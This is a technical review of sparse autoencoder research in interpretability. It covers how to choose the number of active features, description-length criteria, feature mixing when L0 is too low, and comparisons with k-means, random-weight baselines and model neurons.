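A likely reason is that training with a small k makes each unit account for a substantial part of the input, while a classifier can also use weaker matches by learning how much weight to give them. A decoder can't reweight features this way, because it adds every active one at full strength. Gao and colleagues saw the consequence when they raised k in SAEs already trained on language models. Small increases improved reconstruction, as Makhzani and Frey had also found, but larger ones made it substantially worse. Training on the loss at k plus one-eighth of the loss at 4k prevented the decline,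 but made reconstruction at k slightly worse.

### Choosing sparsity by counting bits

Besides classification accuracy, researchers before 2015 could use the minimum description length (MDL) principle to choose how many features should be active. MDL selects the model that gives the shortest complete description of the data. In sparse coding, that description consists of the dictionary, the codes and the reconstruction errors. Another active feature is worth including only if it shortens the description of the errors by more bits than it adds to the code.

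Ramírez and Sapiro (2011) used this principle in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* to choose both the sparsity level and the dictionary size. They complained that researchers had no theoretical guidelines for these settings and relied on cross-validation or ad hoc methods. Their example was an image-denoising method based on K-SVD with six parameters to tune, whose values were justified only by their performance.

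In principle, their method finds the best model for every combination of dictionary size and maximum number of active features, then keeps the combination with the shortest description. An outcome with probability P takes −log₂ P bits to describe, so one with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits.

Ramírez and Sapiro called their algorithms parameter-free and reported state-of-the-art results. However, someone still has to choose probability models for the errors, coefficients and dictionary, and a different choice could change the sparsity level. Ramírez and Sapiro also noted that if each input has its own description, the best number of active features can vary between inputs. Language-model researchers explored that possibility in 2024.

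### The Goldilocks zone

In their 2022 experiments on artificial data, Conjecture's researchers found that sparse autoencoders recovered the true features best with a middle range of L1 coefficients, which they called a "Goldilocks zone". Larger dictionaries needed larger coefficients, so the researchers had to search for both settings together.

Low reconstruction error was not enough to identify the zone, because the error was also low when the L1 coefficient was too small and the features were wrong. The shape of the error curve was more informative. As the coefficient rose, the error stayed roughly constant over a range and then jumped. The L1 term had a similar plateau before it fell to zero, and the dictionary recovered the features well where the two plateaus overlapped. A dictionary that was too small produced no plateau, because any sparsity harmed reconstruction. The Conjecture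 team suggested looking for these plateaus in real models.

### Setting L0 directly

With an L1 penalty, researchers have to train several SAEs to get one with the L0 they want. Gao and colleagues adopted Makhzani and Frey's activation function, under the name TopK, partly to avoid this. At the same L0, their TopK SAEs also reconstructed activations better than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, and the difference grew with dictionary size.

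They then measured how reconstruction depends on both k and the number of features, n. For SAEs trained on GPT-4, they fitted this formula:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The error is relative to that of always predicting the average activation. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second does not depend on n, so it would remain even with an unlimited number of features. For about a million features, the formula gives an error of 0.36 at k = 32, 0.31 at k = 64 and 0.28 at k = 128.

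Reconstruction error keeps falling as k, the number of active features, rises, so minimizing it doesn't identify the best k. The formula applies only to small k, but larger values don't help, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the number of dimensions.

Minimizing L0 at a given error does not work either. As Gao and colleagues pointed out, an SAE with k = 1 and unlimited features could reconstruct every input perfectly by using a separate direction for each one, but it would reveal no structure in the data.

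They also tried measures closer to the purpose of an SAE, using GPT-2 Small, and these gave conflicting answers:

- **Known concepts:** For 61 labelled classification tasks, they recorded how well the best single feature predicted the label. The scores improved as k rose, then got worse.
- **Simple explanations:** Explanations based on short patterns of tokens fitted the features better when k was small.
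- **Effects on the output:** Removing one feature affected fewer of the model's predictions when k was larger, until k reached 512, close to the model's 768 dimensions.

### Letting the number vary by input

TopK activates the same number of features for every token. Gao and colleagues thought it would probably be better to fix only the average.

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, did this by keeping the largest activations across a whole batch. Suppose that k = 2 and the batch contains two inputs, whose four features have these values:

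| | Feature values | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 |
| Input 2 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.6 |

Both methods keep four values, but BatchTopK replaces the weak 0.2 with the 0.7 from the other input.

After training, an input's code should not depend on what else is in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore recorded the smallest activation kept in each of several batches and used the average of these as a fixed threshold for every feature. This makes a trained BatchTopK SAE a JumpReLU SAE with one shared threshold.

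Bussmann and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, with k between 16 and 64. It reconstructed activations better than TopK on both models. It also reconstructed them better than JumpReLU, but on Gemma the JumpReLU reconstructions disturbed the model's predictions less, except at k = 16. The number of active features ranged from one to more than 80 per token. Many of the lowest counts came from the marker at the start of each text, which carries little information. They did not test whether people could interpret the features.

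BatchTopK still needs a value for the average number of active features per token. It also assumes that the number for each token is drawn independently, according to the probability model that *Priors in Time* (2025) derives for it. In real text, neighboring tokens may have similar numbers of active features.

*SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) adds a small network that estimates k for each input. HierarchicalTopK instead trains one SAE at several sparsity levels. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares five types of SAE, including HierarchicalTopK.

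### Description length for SAEs

Description length returned in 2024, when Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treated an SAE's code as a message describing an activation vector. If the dictionary has D features and each active value takes B bits, the message needs at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits

Encoding each active feature takes log₂ D bits to identify which of the D features it is, plus the bits for its value. For an SAE on GPT-2 with 25,000 features, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per value, the total is 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 original activations at the same precision would take 5,376 bits.

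At the other extreme, Ayonrinde and colleagues imagined a dictionary with one direction for every possible 128-token sequence, so that L0 is 1. They gave its length as 13,993 bits, but they got this figure by multiplying B by log₂ D instead of adding them. Their formula gives about 2,006 bits, which is still longer than the SAE's code, but by much less. They acknowledged that the comparison is uneven, because the SAE loses some information and the two alternatives do not.

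They then trained SAEs of different sizes on MNIST and compared those with the same reconstruction error. SAEs with few features and a high L0 learned small sections of digits, and those with many features and a low L0 learned something close to whole digits. The SAE with the shortest description length, which was measured without using any labels, fell in between, and its features were strokes that several digits could share. Makhzani and Frey had seen the same progression in 2013, although they varied only k, the number of active units, and kept the total number of units fixed.

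Ayonrinde and colleagues also explained why the lowest L0 is not always best. Suppose that two features, A and B, are each present in 10% of inputs, independently of each other. An SAE could have one unit for each, or three units for "A only", "B only" and "both", of which at most one is active at a time. The three-unit version always has the lower L0, here 0.19 instead of 0.20, but its code is longer, averaging 0.95 bits per input instead of 0.94. If A and B occur together in 8% of inputs, the three-unit version also has the shorter code, at 0.69 bits.

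### When too few features are active

Ramírez and Sapiro had to choose a sparsity level, but they used sparsity only as a modelling tool. In interpretability, sparsity is also a hypothesis about the language model. If some number of the model's own features really are active on each token, an SAE's L0 can be wrong, either too high or too low.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argued in *Sparse but Wrong* that many SAEs have the wrong L0. They found that if L0 is too low, training mixes features that tend to occur together, because the mixtures reconstruct the data better than the true features do. Researchers often plot reconstruction error against L0 and treat any reasonably low L0 as acceptable.

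Their simplest example has two features at right angles. The first occurs alone in 40% of inputs, both occur together in another 40%, and neither occurs in the remaining 20%. Each has strength 1 when present. The SAE has two units but can activate only one at a time. Unit 2 represents the second feature throughout. The table gives the squared error when unit 1 represents only the first feature and when it represents a 0.6 to 0.4 mixture of the two.

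| Input | Share of inputs | Error with separate features | Error with a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| First feature only | 40% | 0 | 0.31 |
| Both features | 40% | 1 | 0.08 |
| Average | | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The mixture makes reconstructions less accurate for inputs with only the first feature, but it improves them by more for inputs with both features. Training to minimize reconstruction error would therefore move unit 1 away from the true feature.

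The example understates the problem because it keeps unit 2 fixed on the second feature, which never occurs alone. If unit 1 represented the first feature and unit 2 represented the sum of both, the error would be zero. Unit 2 would then resemble the separate unit for "both" in Ayonrinde and colleagues' example.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved a more general result for TopK SAEs whose encoder and decoder share weights. If the true features are at right angles and some inputs contain more than k of them, the true dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so gradient descent would move away from it even if training started there.

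An SAE can mix correlated features when its L0 is too low. In one experiment with five features, two were active on average, and one was correlated with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with a matching L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. Another SAE started at the correct solution but had an L0 of 1.8, and its directions for the four features each gained a component of the feature they were correlated with. The component had the same sign as the correlation and did not appear when the features were uncorrelated.

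The proof does not fully explain these results, because it predicts a positive mixture whenever two features can occur together, even if they are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. A likely reason is that the proof leaves out the offset c, which can supply a missing feature's average contribution. An active direction then has to supply only the difference from that average, which is negative when the two features tend not to occur together.

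In a larger experiment, with 50 features of which 11 were active on average, an SAE with an L0 of 11 again learned the true features. With an L0 of 18, many features were still correct, but with an L0 of 5, none were fully correct. The SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while the true dictionary, also limited to 5 active features, had an error of 4.88. On a plot of error against L0, the wrong dictionary would therefore have looked better than the true one.

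The damage was also hard to undo. SAEs whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 learned the correct features, but those whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 kept many wrong ones. Makhzani and Frey had also started with a high k and lowered it, though to prevent dead units.

### A diagnostic from the dictionary

In a real language model, the correct L0 is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proposed estimating it from the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of dictionary directions. If training mixes a common feature into many directions, those directions become more alike. For example, two perpendicular directions reach a similarity of 0.09 once the same feature has a weight of 0.3 in both.

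In the experiment with 50 features, this measure was lowest at the true L0 of 11. When the SAE had only 25 units, the measure was lowest at an L0 near 7.6, the average number of the 25 most frequent features that were active at once. As in the Conjecture experiments, the right setting depended on the size of the dictionary.

They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, which was also roughly where the features did best on a benchmark of more than 100 labelled classification tasks. Most of the openly available SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100. Their estimate of 200 to 250 for one layer of Gemma suggests that SAEs for models of that kind are often too sparse, but they tested only a few layers of two small models.

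The diagnostic was less precise on real models than on artificial data. For one layer of Gemma, the curve was nearly flat over a wide range that included its lowest point, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the "elbow" where the similarity begins to rise, which matched the classification results better. They recommend using the measure alongside other tests, mainly to rule out an L0 that is too low.

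A low similarity also doesn't show that the features are right. Random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would have an average similarity of about 0.017, and principal components would have a similarity of zero. The measure is informative only for comparing SAEs of the same size trained on the same data. It could also mislead if the model's own features overlap systematically, as features for related concepts might.

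A single L0 may not suit every feature. Some Gemma features appeared cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others were more mixed. JumpReLU SAEs did better than BatchTopK SAEs at such high values, possibly because JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each feature. On artificial data, JumpReLU SAEs also reached an L0 close to the true value across a wide range of penalty coefficients, much like the plateaus in the Conjecture experiments.

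Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried using the similarity measure to adjust L0 automatically during training. This worked well on artificial data but needed a lot of tuning on real language models. The measure responds slowly to changes in L0 and is nearly flat above the right value, so the procedure can easily set L0 too low and leave the SAE with permanently mixed features.

### A larger test with known features

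In *SynthSAEBench*, the same two researchers built a more realistic artificial dataset (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with correlations and hierarchies among the features and an average of 34 active at once. They trained SAEs with 4,096 features, since an SAE for a language model probably also has fewer features than the model.

No SAE came close to detecting the true features perfectly at any L0 from 15 to 45. The best F1 score was about 0.88. At higher L0, the SAEs detected more occurrences of each feature but also made more false detections. The best L0 therefore depends partly on whether missed occurrences or false detections matter more, even when the true features are known.

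Reconstruction was again a poor guide to feature quality. The matching pursuit design, MP-SAE, reconstructed the data best but recovered the features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own, learned the best features despite poor overall reconstruction.

### What could replace classification accuracy

Classification accuracy worked as a criterion in 2013 because the features were meant for classification. It can still help when researchers have labels for what they want to find. MacMillan and Ouellette used labelled storms to score the features of SAEs trained on a weather model. The best cyclone feature, from an SAE with 4,096 features and k = 32, had an F1 score of 0.48, while the best single neuron scored 0.01.

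Researchers often train SAEs on language models to find concepts that nobody has labelled. Labelled tasks cover only concepts that people already thought to look for, so the k that suits those tasks may not suit other concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark also has this limitation, even with more than 100 tasks.

Researchers in 2026 still choose k by compromise. *AudioSAE* (2026), a study of audio models, tried values from 25 to 200 and settled on 50 as the best balance of reconstruction, sparsity and compression. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) used SAEs to help estimate causal effects from text. Smaller values of k generally gave more accurate estimates, but larger ones gave confidence intervals with better coverage. The paper recommends choosing k according to which measure matters most, and calls for further guidance.

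A replacement criterion would need to be best at a specific L0 for a given dictionary size, without relying on labels. It would also have to reject mixed features even when they reconstruct the data well. Researchers can check both requirements on artificial data, but only under the assumptions built into that data. On a real language model, they would also need to test whether the model uses the features.

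Description length meets the first requirement if it includes the bits needed to describe the reconstruction error, as it did in Ramírez and Sapiro's work. Ayonrinde and colleagues counted only the bits in the code, so they had to compare SAEs with equal reconstruction error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso objected that the method therefore can't choose L0 for a fixed dictionary size, since changing L0 also changes the error. Counting the bits for the error as well would remove that objection.

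Choosing L0 by description length would still require choosing a level of precision. Image pixels are whole numbers, so an exact description has a definite length. Activations are continuous, however, and describing them more precisely takes more bits and can justify more active features. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow the acceptable error to be defined by how much the reconstruction changes the language model's predictions, which would base the choice of L0 on information the model uses.

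## Simple and random baselines that did as well

Choosing k well improves an SAE, but a simpler method might work as well. To find out, researchers compare the SAE with a baseline, which is either a simpler method or a randomized version of the same method. In 2011, three studies compared learned image features with such baselines, and the learned features often had little or no advantage. Interpretability researchers have run similar tests since 2023, with similar results.

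### K-means against sparse autoencoders

Coates, Lee and Ng (2011), in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, compared sparse autoencoders with k-means clustering and with sparse restricted Boltzmann machines (RBMs), which are probabilistic networks with binary hidden units. Every method went through the same steps:

1. Cut random 6-by-6-pixel patches from unlabelled images, even out their brightness and contrast, and "whiten" them, which removes the correlations between pixels.
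2. Learn 1,600 features from the patches.
3. Compute the features at every position in a labelled image. A 32-by-32-pixel image has 729 positions.
4. Add up each feature's activations in each quarter of the image, which gives 6,400 numbers.
5. Train a linear classifier on these numbers.

K-means learns 1,600 centroids, each the average of a cluster of patches. Coates and colleagues tried two ways of turning them into a code. The "hard" encoder gives the nearest centroid a 1 and all others a 0. The "triangle" encoder computes

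aᵢ = max(0, μ − zᵢ)

where zᵢ is the distance from the patch to centroid i and μ is the average distance to all the centroids. If the distances to four centroids are 1, 2, 3 and 6, the average is 3. The hard code is then (1, 0, 0, 0) and the triangle code is (2, 1, 0, 0). In practice, about half the features in a triangle code are zero.

| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on NORB |
|---|---|---|
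| K-means, hard encoder | 68.6% | 96.9% |
| Sparse RBM | 72.4% | 96.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 73.4% | 96.9% |
| K-means, triangle encoder | 77.9% | 97.0% |
| K-means, triangle encoder, 4,000 features | 79.6% | 97.2% |

The results in the last row were better than any previously published for either dataset. On CIFAR-10, changing the encoder but not the dictionary-learning method raised the accuracy of k-means by 9.3 percentage points and moved it from last place to first. Adding features gained another 1.7 points. Computing the features at every second pixel instead of every pixel lowered accuracy by at least 3 points, enough to reduce the sparse RBM to about the level of k-means with the hard encoder. On NORB the methods barely differed, and Coates and colleagues concluded that most of the performance there came from the network's structure.

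The study doesn't show that k-means learns a better dictionary, because only k-means used the triangle encoder. The sparse autoencoder may also have been at a disadvantage because retuning its several settings, such as the target level of activity, for every number of features would have taken too much computation. Coates and colleagues considered it an advantage of k-means that only the number of features needed tuning.

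K-means on whitened patches produced sharply localized edges, very similar to those from the sparse autoencoder. Edge-like patterns were the main result of Olshausen and Field's 1996 paper, but by 2011 they were no longer evidence for sparse coding in particular.

### Random patches and random weights

A second study that year, *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization* (Coates and Ng, 2011), separated the effects of the dictionary and the encoder. It paired dictionaries built in several ways with different encoders on CIFAR, NORB and Caltech 101. Dictionaries from vector quantization, the family of methods that includes k-means, were as useful as those from sparse coding. Dictionaries filled with randomly chosen training examples, which require no learning, were as useful too. The choice of encoder mattered more, and a simple one-pass encoder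 was often good enough.

One of Coates and Ng's encoders applied soft thresholding to Dᵀx, the dot products of the input with the dictionary directions. For positive values, this is an SAE's ReLU encoder with those directions as its weights. Apart from scale, it is also the first step of ISTA when the search for a sparse code starts from zero. Coates and Ng got state-of-the-art classification results on CIFAR and NORB with little or no training of the dictionary and, in the simplest case, no search.

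A dictionary of random patches still depends on the data, because the patches come from it. *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Saxe, Koh and colleagues, 2011) studied networks with random weights, which are set without any data. These networks apply each filter at every position in an image and then pool the responses of neighboring positions. Some of them produce useful features, because a random filter still responds more to some spatial frequencies than to others, and pooling makes the response less dependent on exact position. Saxe and colleagues found that a surprising share of the performance of some leading methods came from the architecture alone, and they suggested using random weights to compare architectures quickly before spending time on training.

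Together, the three studies show that a learned dictionary may score well because of the encoder, the number of features, the data or the architecture. To attribute a good score to learning, researchers have to replace the learned dictionary with an unlearned one, keep everything else the same and see whether the score falls.

### What a baseline can test

In image classification, equal accuracy was enough to show that the simpler method was sufficient. Researchers use SAEs on language models for three purposes, and each needs its own baselines.

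| Question | Typical test | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Are the features useful for a task? | Detect a concept, or steer the model's output | A classifier on raw activations, or a prompt |
| Are the features interpretable? | Predict from a description when a feature will be active | Neurons, k-means directions, or features from a random network |
| Are the features faithful to the model? | Change a feature and check its effect on the output | Random directions, or an SAE with random parts |

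A feature can pass one test and fail another. A feature for Arabic script would be interpretable, and useful for sorting documents, even if the language model ignored it. The model could also rely heavily on a direction that no person can describe.

### Detecting and steering known concepts

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested the usefulness of SAEs by probing, or training a simple classifier to detect a concept from a model's activations. They used 113 datasets and four difficult conditions: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. If SAE features correspond to concepts, a probe that uses them should need less data and be more robust.

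SAE probes did win on some of the 113 datasets, but with that many, even a method with no real advantage will sometimes come first by chance. The researchers therefore compared two toolkits, one with only ordinary methods and one that also had SAE probes, and selected a method from each without looking at the test results. Adding the SAE probes brought no consistent improvement. One reply is that the weakness lies in the SAEs rather than in sparse codes in general, since Barin-Pacela and colleagues got better probing results with per-sample inference and a classically learned dictionary.

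Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results in March 2025 from trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. A linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Probes on a single SAE feature did much worse. Probes on more features could fit the training data but generalized less well. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also generalized less well, which suggests that the SAE had discarded some relevant information. The team then made SAE research a lower priority.

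AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, covers detection and steering on two Gemma 2 models. For detection, the score is the probability that a method ranks a random text containing the concept above a random text without it, so guessing scores 0.5. A very simple method did best or close to best. It subtracts the average activation for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it, and uses the difference as a direction. Its average score was 0.94, compared with 0.70 for SAE features chosen by their automatically written labels. Choosing the SAE features with labelled examples instead raised their score to 0.92, so most of the gap came from poor labels, and the dictionary usually contained a suitable feature.

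The gap in steering was larger. On a scale from 0 to 2, asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.89 on average, and SAE features scored 0.17. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov replied in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025) that the features that respond to a concept in the input rarely produce it in the output. Selecting features by their effect on the output made SAE steering two to three times better and brought it close to methods trained on labelled data.

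*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) offers a broader reply to all of these tests. Somebody has to name a concept before writing a prompt for it or labelling examples of it, but an SAE can find concepts that nobody had thought of. SAEs could therefore lose on known concepts and still be worth using. This argument doesn't show that they are the best tool for discovery. That would require comparing them with other discovery methods, such as clustering the activations or asking a language model to look for patterns in the text.

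### Interpretable features without a trained model

Klindt and colleagues (2023) also found that k-means produced more interpretable directions than SAEs did in networks trained to recognize images. To measure interpretability, they developed an automatic score for how visually coherent a direction is and checked it against a large set of human judgments about neurons.

This doesn't necessarily carry over to language models. Assigning each input to one cluster may work well when most images have one main subject. A language model's activation vector may combine dozens of features, and k-means would need a separate cluster for each common combination.

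As a control, Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE in 2023 on the activations of a transformer with random weights, which had learned nothing. They scored each feature by how well a language model could predict its activations from a written description. The median score was higher for the random transformer than for the trained one.

Their explanation was that the random transformer's features mostly responded to single tokens. Even with random weights, a transformer gives each token its own vector, and each layer transforms that vector in a fixed way, so the SAE can find a direction for a common word. "Active on the word *the*" describes such a feature briefly and accurately, so the feature gets a high score even though the model never learned it. A feature from the trained model might respond to a word only in legal documents, which is more interesting but harder to describe and predict,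 so it may score lower.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues later ran the control on a wide range of Pythia models, randomizing the weights in several ways. Their 2025 preprint was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, but the 2026 conference version has a narrower title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In many settings, SAEs trained on random transformers had interpretability scores and reconstruction quality similar to those of SAEs trained on the real ones. Heap and colleagues suggested that text may have a sparse structure, which a random network largely preserves. They also said that some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, but that you can't tell which ones from average scores.

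According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers accepted the results but thought the automated scoring partly explained them. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) noted that a score based on written explanations depends on the quality of the explanation and of the predictions made from it, as well as on the feature. A one-sentence description may miss whatever distinguishes a complex feature from a simple one.

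If this reply defends SAEs successfully, the score can't also be used as evidence for them. If the scoring method can't distinguish a trained transformer from a random one, a high score for the trained one is weak evidence of what it has learned. Tests that intervene on the model, such as Bricken and colleagues' removal of the Arabic feature, provide stronger evidence.

### SAEs with random parts

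Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the SAE. They tried three designs:

- **Random decoder:** The dictionary directions are random and never change. Training adjusts only the rest of the SAE.
- **Random encoder:** The encoder weights are random and never change. Training adjusts the thresholds and the dictionary.
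- **Nearly random decoder:** Training can move each dictionary direction, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.

The random decoder is similar to what Coates and Ng did with random patches. In the version reported below, Korznikov and colleagues drew the directions at random but matched the overall covariance of real activations, so the dictionary contained some information about the data.

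They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on 500 million tokens' worth of activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Besides reconstruction, they measured how well the single best feature could detect a labelled concept, and whether changing features could edit one fact without disturbing others. For example, an edit might make the model place Paris in Japan, but the model should still complete a sentence about the people of Paris by saying that they speak French. The editing score is the average of the two parts, success in changing the target and success in leaving other facts alone. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160:

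| SAE | Explained variance | Detection with one feature | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Nearly random decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues concluded that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, and that current measures therefore cannot show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. In their summary, the baselines score 0.69 on detection and 0.73 on editing, while trained SAEs score 0.72 on both. But the detection score comes from the baseline with a random decoder and the editing score from the one with a nearly random decoder, and no single baseline came close to the trained SAEs on every measure.

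The differences also look smaller than they are because the scales do not start at zero. Guessing gives a detection score of 0.5. An edit that changes nothing would also score about 0.5, since it gets no credit for changing the target but full credit for leaving everything else alone. In editing, the fully trained SAE scored 0.22 above that level and the random decoder only about 0.05 above it. In layer 19, the fully trained SAE scored 0.512 and the baselines between 0.491 and 0.509, so the test is almost uninformative for that layer.

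In Korznikov and colleagues' significance tests, across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for detection and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three training runs per design, the tests could easily have missed smaller differences.

The nearly random decoder is the strongest baseline and also the least random. Korznikov and colleagues calculated that the chance of a given feature lying within the permitted range of any of the 73,728 starting directions is below 1 in 10³¹⁵, and inferred that the SAE could not be representing the model's features. However, a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction. A random starting direction is almost perpendicular to any particular feature, so training can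 raise its similarity to that feature from near zero to about 0.6, which is enough for the baseline to learn a noisy copy of each feature.

The results with tighter limits support this reading, because a small learned component made most of the difference. At a limit of 0.95, the free component is at most 0.31, but explained variance was 0.69, compared with 0.43 for a fully frozen decoder that started from the same kind of random directions. The editing score was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the frozen decoder.

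In both designs with a random or nearly random decoder, training could also change the encoder freely. The encoder determines when a feature is active, and both the detection test and the interpretability score depend only on that. On the interpretability score, measured here as prediction accuracy, the nearly random decoder got 0.88 and the fully trained SAE got 0.90. This would be expected if performance depends mostly on the encoder, as Coates and Ng found in 2011. With a random encoder, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

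On the detection test, even a random encoder scored 0.638, well above guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since a few of its tens of thousands of features will match any given concept by chance, and the test uses labels to pick the best one. A high detection score from a wide SAE is therefore weak evidence unless a random SAE of the same width scores much lower.

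Another test used artificial data, with 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK explained 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the 3,200 features. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs did about as badly, while TopK recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, all four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK then recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones.

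This confirms that good reconstruction does not guarantee correct features, but the test has unusually many active features for its number of dimensions. By the calculation that Barin-Pacela and colleagues used, even a search with the true dictionary would need about 100 dimensions for this problem, or 200 with the constant factor from their experiments. If Gemma had 73,728 features with 160 active, the search would need about 980 or 1,960 dimensions, and Gemma has 2,304. TopK's success shows that SAEs can sometimes learn the dictionary even under these conditions, so the data doesn't fully explain why the other designs failed.

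Noise in the benchmark could also make different SAEs look alike. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs and the source of several of the measures above. Chanin found that two of its other measures should not be used, and that the rest were noisy and not very good at telling SAEs apart. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing the evaluation methods, not SAEs in general. They propose that anyone introducing a new design first show that it clearly beats partly random versions of itself.

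### The neuron as a baseline

The simplest baseline for an SAE is the model's own neurons, here meaning the hidden units of its MLP layers. Using them requires no extra training and introduces no reconstruction error. They are also part of the model's computation, so researchers don't have to prove that the model has them, only that people can understand them.

In 2023, most neurons in language models seemed impossible for people to interpret. The median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer transformer scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

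Bricken and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect mixed neurons. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and the text contains four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron is on only for context A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among the other three. The average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The mixed neuron gives a lower loss, even though nothing is in superposition. But the example does not show that the neuron will mix unrelated contexts. Any pair gives the same loss, so even a slight advantage for grouping similar contexts would favor a neuron that does so.

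Researchers returned to neurons in January 2026, when Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a set of features as SAEs do. They used these neurons to trace how a model computes its output. Arora and Wu had also led the work on AxBench.

Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in October. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers, its author included, had misread the early evidence for superposition. The best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both.

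Cammarata's main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which treat each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". About 90% of the poles had one main role, often with smaller related ones. Another 7% had two related roles, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. In Cammarata's account, most apparent mixtures arise because a neuron's role spreads to related cases during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

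Cammarata acknowledges that these percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the audit includes. Auditors with a loose enough idea of relatedness could find one job in almost any set of examples. The natural control would be to give the same auditors random directions or shuffled examples and count how often they still find one main job. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford, a co-author of AxBench, said the essay amounted to little more than a hunch.

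Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report firmer measurements in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its subnetworks for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, which a judge model used to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

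That last test is fairly easy, because random text seldom resembles the text that activates a neuron. In a similar test by Korznikov and colleagues, SAEs with nearly random decoders scored 0.88. Tigges and colleagues also ran a harder test. They switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from its description, which reversed 73% of the repairable damage. This tests both interpretability and faithfulness, since a neuron would fail if its description were vague or if the model ignored it.

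The sparsity result came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. The original experiment kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons (7.8%) in the selected experts, but left untouched another expert that is always on. Models in the Gemma 3 family had to keep between 21.5% and 37.9% of their neurons. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number, and the number is what a person explaining one prediction has to deal with. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

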